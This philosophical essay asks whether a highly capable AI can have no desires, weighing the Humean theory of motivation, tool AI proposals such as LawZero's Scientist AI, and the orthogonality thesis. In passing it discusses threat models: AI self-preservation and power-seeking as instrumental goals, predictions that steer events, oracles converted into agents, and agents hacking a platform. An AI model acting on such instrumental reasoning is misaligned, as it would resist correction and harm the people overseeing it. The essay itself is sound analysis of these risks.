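# Can a highly capable AI lack motivation? The Humean theory of motivation and the evidence from trained models

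## Capability, goals and what it would mean for an AI to want nothing

A motivationally inert AI would predict, reason and solve problems well while having no desires about how the world turns out. Whether such a system can exist is partly a question in the philosophy of mind, about how belief relates to motivation. It also matters for AI safety, because many worries about advanced AI assume that the system is trying to achieve something. The Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. This seems to leave room for a machine that knows a great deal and wants nothing. Proposals for "tool AI", meaning AI that gives answers or performs bounded functions without pursuing goals of its own, depend on such a machine being possible. So does the work of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist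 Yoshua Bengio. Its paper *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding of any depth can exist without preferences about how events unfold.

Three systems in use in 2026 make the question more concrete. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google weather model that produces a new global forecast every hour, each one a set of 64 possible versions of the next 15 days. Training reduced the model's continuous ranked probability score, a measure of error. For one quantity at one place and time, this is the average gap between the forecast values and the actual value, minus half the average gap among the forecast values themselves. A model lowers its score by forecasting close to the truth and by spreading its forecasts about as widely as its errors warrant. Models of this kind are very capable. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation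 met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's machine-learning system beats its physics-based one on most variables, with medium-range errors 5 to 15% lower. But it is hard to find anything for such a model to want, since its score would be the same whether an accurately forecast hurricane hit a city or missed it.

The chess engine Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on the fastest machines it can search more than 500 million positions a second. The 2026 release, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 more Elo rating points in its developers' tests. The engine looks ahead through moves and replies and plays the move that leads to the best position it can find. If the opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it takes another. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and the description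 fits, but only within the game. The engine searches only legal chess moves, and none of them can stop someone from closing the program.

The coding agent is the hard case. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests. It might run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. That looks a good deal like wanting the tests to pass. Yet the user set the goal, and the same model would have pursued a different one if asked. One successful session can't show whether the model merely carries out instructions, with no desire about tests, or has a more general desire, such as to do what users ask, and passes the tests as a means to that.

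### Terms

*Capability* is how well a system predicts, reasons and solves problems, regardless of what it is used for. A *desire* is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about. A machine could have desires in this sense without being conscious. A desire is *final* if its object is wanted for its own sake and *instrumental* if its object is wanted as a means to something else. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, protects its queen through most of a game but sacrifices it when doing so forces mate, so if it has desires at all, its desire to keep the queen is instrumental.

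*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is selected, and adapts, to bring about particular outcomes. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in order to reach goals. Both come in degrees, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) arranges some familiar cases in order: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. Levine also tests whether a thermostat's behaviour adapts by supposing that its output is rewired to drive an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then calls for more cooling the colder the room gets, because its behaviour tracks the temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same.

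Some people object that software cannot have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but thinks it fails for AI agents, whose behaviour people increasingly describe and predict by asking what the agents are trying to do. He cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. This is good evidence that talk of goals is useful, but weaker evidence that the agents really have them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, it is as hard to establish objectively that a system wants nothing as that it wants something.

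A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them.

In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a large body of existing text and adjust it to give higher probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, comes next. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. In bits, the penalty is 1 when *p* is one half and 3 when *p* is one eighth.

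*Reinforcement learning* lets the model act, scores the result, and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. A model trained this way does not necessarily want a high score. As Levine notes, it can end up pursuing something else, especially in settings unlike those of its training.

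A *scaffold*, or harness, is ordinary code around a model that calls it repeatedly and can turn its answers into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in OpenAI's coding agent. The code sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

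These distinctions matter because a desire could belong to the trained network, to the network in a particular conversation, or to the network together with its scaffold, so anyone asking whether an AI wants anything needs to specify which. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that a scaffold, further training on instructions, or reinforcement learning can easily make it so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a bare text predictor imitates agents, because it imitates people, who have goals.

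### Three meanings of "inert"

A system that is inert in the strictest sense has no desires. It may represent the fact that a bridge is about to collapse, and may state it when asked, but it has no preference about whether the bridge stands or falls.

People sometimes describe an AI as wanting nothing when they mean something weaker, that its only desire is to answer correctly. That desire could still lead to harm. A system that wants its forecasts to come true can fit them to the world, but it can also issue forecasts that change the world to match. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling it performative prediction. A desire to be right could also give a system reasons to want more data, more computing power and enough time to finish its calculations.

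A system can also have desires but lack any means of acting on them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but, as they describe the condition, cannot act on the world. Such a person still wants things. Much of the older work on AI "oracles", machines that only answer questions, imagined a finished superintelligence confined in this way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, contrast that with their own aim of training a system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

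Even careful writers on the subject conflate the three meanings. Fornasiere and colleagues describe their target as an idealised scientist who "cares only to understand the world", which is a desire. But in a note they describe a stricter case, a system that would average over two theories that fit all past observations equally well, with no drive to find out which is true. From here on, "motivationally inert" means having no desires at all, with a warning wherever an argument covers only systems whose sole desire is to answer correctly or systems that lack the means to act.

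### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

LawZero's researchers divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. They define *goal-directedness* as the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another even when all else is equal.

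Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate symmetry with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Suppose a fraction *p* of the cases that look alike belong to class A. If training uses the same −log penalty as pretraining, the classifier does best by reporting a probability of exactly *p*. If the designer doubles the weight on class A, the best report becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is two thirds when *p* is one half. They count the skewed classifier as having a preference and the plain one as having none. They are convincing about the plain classifier but less so about the skewed one, because a smoke alarm that errs towards sounding does not necessarily want fires. A bias in a system's reports becomes a desire about the world only if the system chooses its reports for their effects.

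The three parts can plainly vary separately, at least on paper:

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | Switching a heater | Slight, and lost on rewiring |
| Weather model | High, in one field | Issuing forecasts | None apparent |
| Chess engine | Superhuman, in one game | Legal moves | Strong, within the game |
| Coding agent | High and broad | Files, commands, the web | Strong during a task; source unclear |
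| Person with locked-in syndrome | Human | None, or nearly none | Human |
| LawZero's planned predictor | High and broad | Giving probabilities | As little as possible |

The dispute is about the last row, the only one that describes something nobody has yet built. Capability and goals have separate definitions, but that doesn't guarantee that one can exist without the other. Height and weight are also defined separately, yet no two-metre adult weighs ten kilograms. The weather model shows that a system can be highly capable without apparent goals when it works in a single field on a fixed kind of question. A general problem-solver has to decide what to look up, which line of thought to follow and when to stop, and making those decisions may or may not involve having goals.

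Other writers divide agency differently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as dimensions meant to be independent of intelligence. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. LawZero's version is more useful here because it lists the capacity for preferences separately.

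### Why the answer matters

The usual argument for expecting trouble from capable AI assumes only that a system has some final desire and correctly believes it is less likely to get what it wants if someone switches it off or changes its goals. The system then has an instrumental reason to prevent both. Bengio and colleagues call self-preservation an instrumental goal in this sense, useful for achieving almost any other goal, and they put greater control over the environment in the same class. Without a final desire, the system could hold the same belief about being switched off, but it would have no reason of its own to resist correction or seek power.

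The words "of its own" matter because an inert system could still be wrong about something important, and a person could still use it to do harm. It might also produce the words of someone who fears death, because it learned from text by or about such people, and a scaffold could turn those words into actions. Removing a system's means of acting does not fully substitute for removing its desires. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system confined to an isolated computer retains some influence through the people who operate it.

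"Can a highly capable AI lack motivation?" contains several questions. One is whether such an AI is possible, which depends on whether the idea of a general problem-solver with no desires is coherent and whether anyone could build one. The Humean theory bears most directly on this question. The question also goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because an AI with no desires would have no final goal.

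Even if a capable AI could lack goals, training might not produce one. Bengio and colleagues (2026) think current methods tend to produce systems that have goals. Pretraining on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning from human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. Fornasiere and colleagues are more hopeful about a different kind of training. They argue that a persistent goal in a complicated world requires many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialised network is unlikely to hit on by chance. The question is therefore what a given training process selects for, and experiments can help answer it.

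Finally, an inert system may not be useful enough for anyone to prefer it. LawZero's researchers hope theirs will assist scientists and check the proposed actions of other AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, but predicts that economic pressure will favour autonomous systems anyway, because human oversight is costly. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. Customers who can buy that may not want a machine that only answers questions. Those who do own such a machine can repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and have a few lines of code carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues name this as one way a user could turn the non-agentic design they propose into an agent.

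## The Humean theory of motivation and the arguments for it

### Hume's argument

The idea that knowledge alone can't move anyone to act comes from two sections of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which Hume published in 1739 and 1740. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argued that reason by itself can't move the will, so it can't compete with passion for control of a person. Most moral philosophers before him had thought the two did compete, and had urged people to side with reason. By "passions" Hume meant desires and emotions of every kind, including some so quiet that a person hardly feels them.

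Hume divided reasoning into two sorts and held that each directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. One sort deals with abstract relations, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The other sort traces causes and effects from experience, which matters only to someone who cares about the cause or the effect. Plenty of people know that salt melts ice, but only those who mind whether visitors slip will salt the steps.

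Hume argued that reason can't hold a passion back either. Only a contrary impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also move the will unaided, which he had just denied. This is why he called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought that what people describe as reason overcoming passion is really a calm passion overcoming a violent one. Calm passions such as benevolence and the love of life can govern conduct while producing little feeling, so people mistake them for reason. This is plausible in many cases, but it also protects the theory from one kind of evidence, since a person who reports acting without any desire may have failed to notice a calm one.

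Hume also argued that a passion is "an original existence" and not a copy of anything. He wrote that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Truth and falsehood depend on whether a copy matches its original, so a passion can't be true or false, and reason can't contradict it. Modern Humeans agree that desires are neither true nor false, but they deny that desires refer to nothing, since wanting a war to end, for example, is about the war.

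Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, called reason "perfectly inert" and argued that moral convictions don't come from reason alone, because they affect what people do and reason alone can't. He allowed reason only two ways of influencing conduct. It can find the means to something a person wants, or it can excite a passion by revealing that a suitable object exists. A hiker who learns of ripe plums round the next bend may start to want one. Hume doesn't make clear whether such a belief can produce a wholly new desire or only direct an existing taste for plums towards these ones. The modern theory requires the existing taste, at least where the new desire comes from reasoning. Scholars dispute what he meant by most of his main claims about reason and morals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* notes, and the modern theory needs its own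 arguments.

### What moves people and what they have reason to do

Hume also held that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger. This is a claim about which preferences are rational, and someone could reject it and still accept everything he said about the causes of action. Philosophers now distinguish *motivating* reasons, which explain why a person acted, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most if not all who write on the subject accept the distinction. In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that he believes contains gin, though it contains petrol. His desire and his belief explain why he mixes and drinks it, so he has a motivating reason to drink it but no normative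 reason.

The Humean theory of motivation concerns only motivating reasons. A Humean can consistently think that everyone has a normative reason not to torture animals, whatever they happen to want. The theory implies only that a person with no relevant desire won't act on that reason. A separate theory, on which all of a person's normative reasons depend on their desires, is often also called "Humean", and it needs its own defence. Michael Smith, the most prominent modern defender of the theory of motivation, wrote in 2024 that he still thought Hume was right about motivation. He also still held a form of moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason.

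### Smith's argument from direction of fit

The argument at the centre of the modern debate comes from Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. It has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must come to fit.
3. A state that the world must come to fit is a desire.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. A belief is also needed, because a goal leads to no particular action until the person believes that some action is a way to reach it. The premise about goals is hard to deny, since explaining an act by the person's reason for it means showing what they were trying to achieve. Most of the dispute is about what "fit" means.

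Philosophers often explain *direction of fit* with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record because it should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world has to change to match it.

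Smith replaced the metaphor with a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive and disposes its holder to make *p* true. For example, someone who sees the kitchen tap running will stop believing that it is off, but if they want it off, they will still want that and will probably turn it off.

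*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) objects that this account relies on an unclear notion of perception. If perceiving that the tap is running already involves believing it, then the definition of belief is circular. If perceiving means only that things look that way, the definition is less reliable, because people often keep a belief that appearances contradict. For example, people who know about refraction still believe that a stick half under water is straight, even though it looks bent.

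Iain Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, points out that some desires also fade when the world fails to match them. A boy who wants to play football for his country may stop wanting it once he realizes he never will. Smith's definition covers only what a state *tends* to do, which allows exceptions, but Law finds difficulties with that wording too. If many desires fade, the tendency no longer clearly distinguishes desires from beliefs.

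The alternative is to say how each state *ought* to behave. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts Smith's causal reading with normative ones, including Sergio Tenenbaum's, on which reasoning about what is true and reasoning about what to do have different proper aims. A normative reading can account for the boy, because his desire wasn't mistaken just because it didn't match the facts, whatever happened to it later. But it weakens the link with action, since a state that the world ought to match need not push anyone to change the world. Smith's argument needs one meaning of "fit" that both separates desires from beliefs and explains why desires move people, and it isn't clear that any single meaning does both.

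Some opponents of the Humean theory grant that motivation needs a state the world must fit, but say that moral beliefs have both directions of fit. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* replies that only a state's dominant direction determines its character and function. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in the same journal, praises him for clarifying the debate but argues that he missed its central issue and did not settle the debate for the Humeans.

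### Sinhababu's two claims

Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it shows only that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason. The desire might have come from reasoning that began with beliefs alone. Smith allows this, since he thinks a rational person who believes she would want something if she were fully rational can come to want it because of that belief, without any earlier desire.

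Neil Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, thinks that this gives away what is distinctive in Hume, since reason would then be passion's master. He therefore defines the theory by two claims:

- *The Desire-Belief Theory of Action*: action requires a desire, and the only other mental state it requires is a means-end belief, meaning a belief that doing one thing is a way of achieving another.
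- *Desire Out? Desire In!*: reasoning can change a desire, as its conclusion, only if at least one of its premises is a desire.

Suppose Ana wants to get to the train station and believes that the number 12 bus goes there. According to the Desire-Belief Theory of Action, this desire and belief are enough to explain why she boards the bus, without a separate act of will or a judgement that she ought to go. A man at the same stop has the same belief but doesn't board, because he wants to go to the market.

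*Desire Out? Desire In!* concerns how Ana came to want to catch the number 12 bus. She wanted to see her brother, and she reasoned from that desire and her beliefs about trains and buses. If she hears that the trains have stopped, she will no longer want to catch the bus, but she will want to see her brother as much as before. If she wants to see him for its own sake, she could not have reasoned her way into that desire from timetables or any other facts, and she could not reason her way out of it. The claim restricts only what reasoning can do, so other causes can still change what she wants. A quarrel might end her affection for him, and several hours without lunch will make her want food.

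In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) restated both claims as "if and only if" statements. A person is motivated to do *A* exactly when she desires some end *E* and believes that doing *A* can raise the probability of *E*. Reasoning creates a desire for a means *M* exactly when it combines a desire for *E* with a belief that *M* would raise the probability of *E*, and it removes the desire for *M* exactly when it breaks up such a combination. The earlier version had mainly stated what is necessary for action, while this one also states what is sufficient for motivation. A person may still not do what she is motivated to do, because a stronger desire may motivate her to do something else.

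In his dissertation, Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, put the consequence for belief into a formula:

∀*x* (*Bx* → ¬(*Cx* ∨ *Rx*))

Here *Bx* means that *x* is a belief, *Cx* that *x* can cause action by itself, and *Rx* that *x* can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. The claim is that no belief can cause action in either way. On Smith's view, no belief can cause action by itself, but some beliefs can cause it through such reasoning. This is why Sinhababu accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians", the followers of Immanuel Kant, who held that reason can move people by itself.

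Much of the interest in the theory comes from ethics. Many philosophers think both that moral judgements are beliefs and that they can motivate by themselves. If the two Humean claims are true of human beings, no human belief could motivate by itself, so at least one of those views is false. Some Humeans regard the theory as true of every possible agent. Sinhababu defends it only as a truth about what human beings do and are psychologically able to do, and thinks it is not a necessary truth.

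### What desire does besides causing action

Critics have long suspected that the Humean theory relies on switching between two senses of "desire". If a desire is any state that can cause action together with a means-end belief, then action trivially requires one. But if a desire is something richer, such as a yearning or an appetite, people seem to do many things without one. Sinhababu responds by adopting a rich sense. He describes five features of desire, each with consequences that could be tested by observation.

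Desire motivates people to act, and it does so more strongly when the desire is stronger and when the person thinks the action is more likely to work. Desire also causes pleasure and displeasure. The pleasure of good news is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire multiplied by the rise in the probability of getting what one wants, so news that raises someone's chance of a job from 10% to 60% should please them about five times as much as news that raises it from 10% to 20%. Vividly imagining the desired thing also causes pleasure, and imagining its loss causes displeasure.

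Desire also directs attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie on the table, not the grain of the wood. Vivid images strengthen a desire's effects, so the smell of food makes a hungry person both more eager to eat and more distracted. Desires are either positive, bringing delight or disappointment, as with the prospect of a good meal, or aversions, bringing relief or anxiety, as with the prospect of missing a flight. When people say they have "no desire" to do something they nevertheless do, such as giving a friend bad news, he thinks they mean that they lack a positive desire, though they are acting on an aversion, perhaps to leaving the friend uninformed.

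This account requires more of a desire than Smith's argument does, where being disposed to bring something about is enough, with or without any feeling. The richer sense of "desire" makes the theory more informative about any particular mind, but also gives critics more to attack. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a fellow neo-Humean reviewed the 2017 book in which he developed the account. The reviewer thought it too quick to say that people enjoy daydreaming about things in proportion to how motivated they are to bring them about, since some people happily daydream about things they would never do, even for a good bribe.

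### Duty, conversion and weakness of will

The classic objection to the Humean theory is that people act from duty, which doesn't feel like doing what one wants. Sinhababu imagines a teacher who has promised to return papers tomorrow when friends turn up on their way to a party. The teacher stays in and says, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do."

In one version of the story, the teacher wavers. The party seems exciting, and facing the students without their papers seems dreadful. Sinhababu takes the dread as a sign of an aversion to breaking promises. An opponent could say that a belief about duty produces both the dread and the action. Sinhababu replies with the case of a man who is surrounded by bees and moves away. The man feels anxious, not disappointed, and no moral belief is involved, so everyone has to accept that aversions exist and feel like this. Since aversion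 already explains the man's anxiety and action, it can also explain the teacher's dread and action.

In the other version, the teacher never seriously considers the party and marks the papers calmly. Sinhababu explains the calm by a lack of vividness, since obligation is an abstract idea that calls up few images and reliable people seldom picture themselves failing. He compares an offer of $100 to jump from a fourth-floor window. His desire to stay alive would lead him to refuse calmly, without imagining the fall. If a billionaire instead promised $100 million to Doctors Without Borders, Sinhababu would have to think about jumping, and his fear would become intense. The explanation is plausible, but it lets the theory fit a calm teacher as easily as an anxious one, so the teacher's mood alone is weak evidence for the theory. A better test is whether feeling and motivation rise together when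 something makes the duty vivid, for example when the teacher pictures the students' faces.

Stephen Darwall's story of Roberta, in *Impartial Reason* (1983), directly challenges *Desire Out? Desire In!*. Roberta grows up in comfort and knows only vaguely that there is suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who have low wages and lung disease. The film shocks her, and she starts spending a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall holds that her awareness of the workers' suffering gave her a new desire that no earlier desire explains.

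Sinhababu takes Roberta's shock as evidence that she already had the relevant desire. People feel dismay when they learn that the world is worse than they thought by standards they already care about, so she probably already had an aversion to people suffering. Darwall objects that she would then have spent time thinking about how to relieve suffering. Sinhababu answers that even a strong desire can be absent from our thoughts when nothing triggers it. He wants his mother to come to no harm, but most days he doesn't think about it because he believes she is safe. He also imagines a somewhat sadistic viewer who watches the same film, understands it just as well, and asks about summer work as one of the management's anti-union thugs. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the reply convincing and added a parallel. A carefree woman reads a gripping account of what happens to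 people who don't save for retirement, suddenly becomes anxious, and starts saving. It would be odd to conclude that she hadn't wanted to be financially secure until then.

Roberta's dismay shows that she cared while she watched the film. It is weaker evidence that she cared beforehand, since the images might have created the aversion. But that wouldn't refute the theory, because *Desire Out? Desire In!* rules out only new desires that arise from beliefs by reasoning. For a counterexample, Darwall would have to show both that Roberta had no relevant desire before the film and that she reasoned her way to one.

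The same account explains weakness of will. Sinhababu describes himself watching television at two in the morning, knowing that he should sleep because he has a workshop the next day. The programme is vivid and the workshop is not, so the desire to keep watching becomes strong enough to control what he does. His weaker, calmer desire still guides his attention when he judges what would be best. This is how people can act against a judgement they still affirm.

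### The argument from simplicity

Sinhababu's replies about duty and about Roberta both appeal to simplicity. An opponent can always say that a belief about a promise or about suffering causes both the feelings and the action. Sinhababu points out that this gives beliefs all the effects of desires, and that every theory of motivation needs desires anyway, since hunger, thirst and lust plainly motivate and reasoning can neither produce nor remove them. If desires can also explain the disputed cases, adding self-motivating beliefs introduces an extra kind of motive that explains nothing more.

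*How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) challenges this. It counts an explanation as simpler if it uses fewer *kinds* of thing, however many instances of each there are. By that measure the Humean theory is less simple than two rivals, because it explains action by two kinds of state, beliefs and desires. A theory on which beliefs alone cause action uses only one kind, as does a theory based on "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate. The paper adds that desires as Sinhababu describes them, with all their effects on feeling and attention, are not simple either.

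Sinhababu answers that the comparison should cover all of psychology, because a theory can always make one phenomenon look simple by inventing a special force for it. The 2022 paper responds that nobody has a theory of all of psychology, and that Sinhababu's own leaves out a great deal, including depression and self-deception. This response is only partly convincing, because we can see without a complete psychology that a theory with ordinary desires and motivating beliefs has more kinds of motive than one with ordinary desires alone. The paper is more convincing about theories that do without desires altogether, since a Humean can't claim to use fewer kinds of state than they do. A Humean would have to argue instead that thirst isn't a belief or a besire. That depends on which theory explains the facts better, a question the paper deliberately sets aside.

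The paper also argues that the best Humean theory probably won't stay simple. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. A desire and a matching belief caused the movement, yet he didn't let go on purpose. To exclude such cases, Smith later added a third element, a capacity for instrumental rationality, which is the ability to put ends and means together properly. But a theory on which beliefs alone cause action must also distinguish letting go from slipping, so it may need a similar addition.

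The paper points out that theories have virtues other than simplicity, and some psychologists and philosophers think that accounts of the mind have grown more complicated as they have improved. The argument from simplicity gives the Humean a modest advantage over opponents who accept ordinary desires and add motivating beliefs, but hardly any over those who try to explain all action without desires.

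## What the Humean theory does and does not imply about machines

According to the Humean theory, action requires a desire, and reasoning produces a new desire only from an earlier one. Both claims could apply to machines, since neither mentions human beings, but Sinhababu supports them with evidence about how people feel and what they pay attention to. He also allows that nonhuman agents with a different psychology may be possible. Smith's argument from direction of fit is easier to extend to machines because it concerns what it is for anything to have a goal, but it supports only the claim about action. Extending the claim about reasoning to machines requires an argument that doesn't depend on human feelings.

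Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out an argument that a system can't revise its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, by learning. He traces the argument to Aristotle and Hume and hopes to find a way around it. To learn, a system has to compare how it is doing with how it should be doing, and adjust itself to close the gap. If it adjusts one of its goals in this way, it must be judging that goal by some further standard. That standard is what it really wants for its own sake, and the adjusted goal was only instrumental. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero came to value its queen, but only as a means to winning, and it has no further standard by which to judge winning. The argument covers any system that learns from feedback, but Petersen doesn't count changes caused by cosmic rays or a hammer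 blow as learning.

### A knower with no desires

Suppose that both Humean claims hold for machines. Beliefs and desires are then distinct states, so there is no obvious contradiction in a system with many beliefs and no desires. Such a system might still be impossible, because one state can depend on another even if the two are distinct. The Humean theory is that a belief can cause action only together with a desire. This leaves open what makes a state a belief, so a Humean could consistently think that only something with desires can have beliefs.

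The claim about reasoning adds something more useful. Suppose a system has no desires when it starts to reason. Its first piece of reasoning can't produce a desire, because there is no desire among the premises. The next piece of reasoning starts from the same position, and so does every later one. If *D*ₙ is the set of the system's desires after *n* steps, and nothing except reasoning changes what it wants, then:

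*D*₀ = ∅ → *D*ₙ = ∅ for every *n*

Such a system could learn all of physics, and every way its operators might switch it off, and still have no preference about whether they did. This is the Humean theory's most encouraging implication for tool AI, because it means that greater knowledge alone would not give goals to a system that had none.

The result no longer holds if the system starts with even one desire. A machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi may conclude that more memory would help, and so come to want memory, and then money to buy it. Going from no desires to one therefore makes a much bigger difference than going from one to two. The result also depends heavily on the condition that only reasoning changes what the system wants.

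### Answers and actions

If action requires a desire, any machine that acts has a desire. A tool that only answers questions fits this claim, because either its answers are not actions of its own or it has at least a desire to answer.

A calculator fits the first description. Someone who wants to know the product of 6 and 3 enters 6 × 3, and the circuits make the display show 18. Only the person acts. If the middle bar of the last digit is broken, the display will read 10, and the calculator will do nothing about it. A shop assistant who tells a customer the same total is acting, perhaps from a wish to help or to keep the job. If the customer mishears 18 as 80, the assistant will repeat it. Unlike the calculator, the assistant is disposed to make sure the customer knows the total.

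Chatbots are harder to classify. If a user misunderstands an answer, a chatbot will often explain it differently, as the shop assistant would. That is some evidence of a desire for the user to understand. But the model may be producing the second answer in the same way as the first, by continuing a text in which one speaker helps another. The Humean theory can't settle which description is right, because it implies only that *if* the answer is an action, there is a desire behind it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an argument by Cappelen and Dever that current language models are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If Cappelen and Dever are right, none of these models is motivationally inert.

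The philosopher Danielle Bromwich argues that even people can be moved to answer a question simply by the belief that the answer expresses, without a desire to answer. Sinhababu replies that people feel displeasure at being unhelpful or saying something false, and that this shows a desire is moving them. The reply is reasonable for people, but nobody can reliably check a chatbot for displeasure. It therefore does little to show that a chatbot would need a desire in order to answer a question sincerely.

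Someone who proposes a tool AI can argue that its answers, like a calculator's display, are not actions, or can accept that it wants to answer and argue that this desire is harmless. Accepting the desire means giving up the claim that the system is strictly inert, and a desire to be right can give a system reasons to change the world. Denying that the system acts may not make it safe either. Petersen points out that a machine that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything else would be just as dangerous if philosophers decided that it had no genuine values.

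### The same knowledge with different goals

The Humean theory also implies that knowledge doesn't determine what a system ultimately wants. Given an agent's ends, its beliefs determine which means it will come to want, but it can't reason from beliefs alone to an end. Two machines could both know everything about a virus, yet one could want to wipe it out and the other to spread it. A machine therefore won't become kind just by learning what kindness requires, or ambitious just by learning how people gain power.

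*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, which makes a similar claim about intelligence. It holds that a system at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom says "more or less" because a few combinations may be impossible. An intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

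The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could be excellent at planning either way. Someone can therefore believe that some goals are irrational and still accept the thesis.

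The Humean theory supports the thesis by blocking one objection to it. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, calls this the motivating belief objection. It can be put as an argument:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will come to hold certain true beliefs, such as beliefs about what is morally right.
2. Anyone who holds these beliefs is motivated by them to act in certain ways.
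3. So sufficiently intelligent agents will all have certain motivations, and they can't have just any final goal.

A Humean rejects the second premise. Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't want to rely on it, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. For example, a machine's belief that it is wrong to turn a hospital into paperclips might give it some motivation to stop, but its desire for paperclips might be stronger. Danaher expects firm moral realists, who think there are moral facts to be discovered, to object that true moral beliefs are likely to be the overwhelming motive.

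Another reply, which Danaher thinks is harder to defeat, is that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. He compares it with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive, which need not include true beliefs. Similarly, a machine might be very good at achieving its goals without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher grants that developers will probably try to build machines that form true beliefs, but Bostrom needs only the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs on the relevant subjects. For example, a machine might be excellent at chemistry and logistics but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

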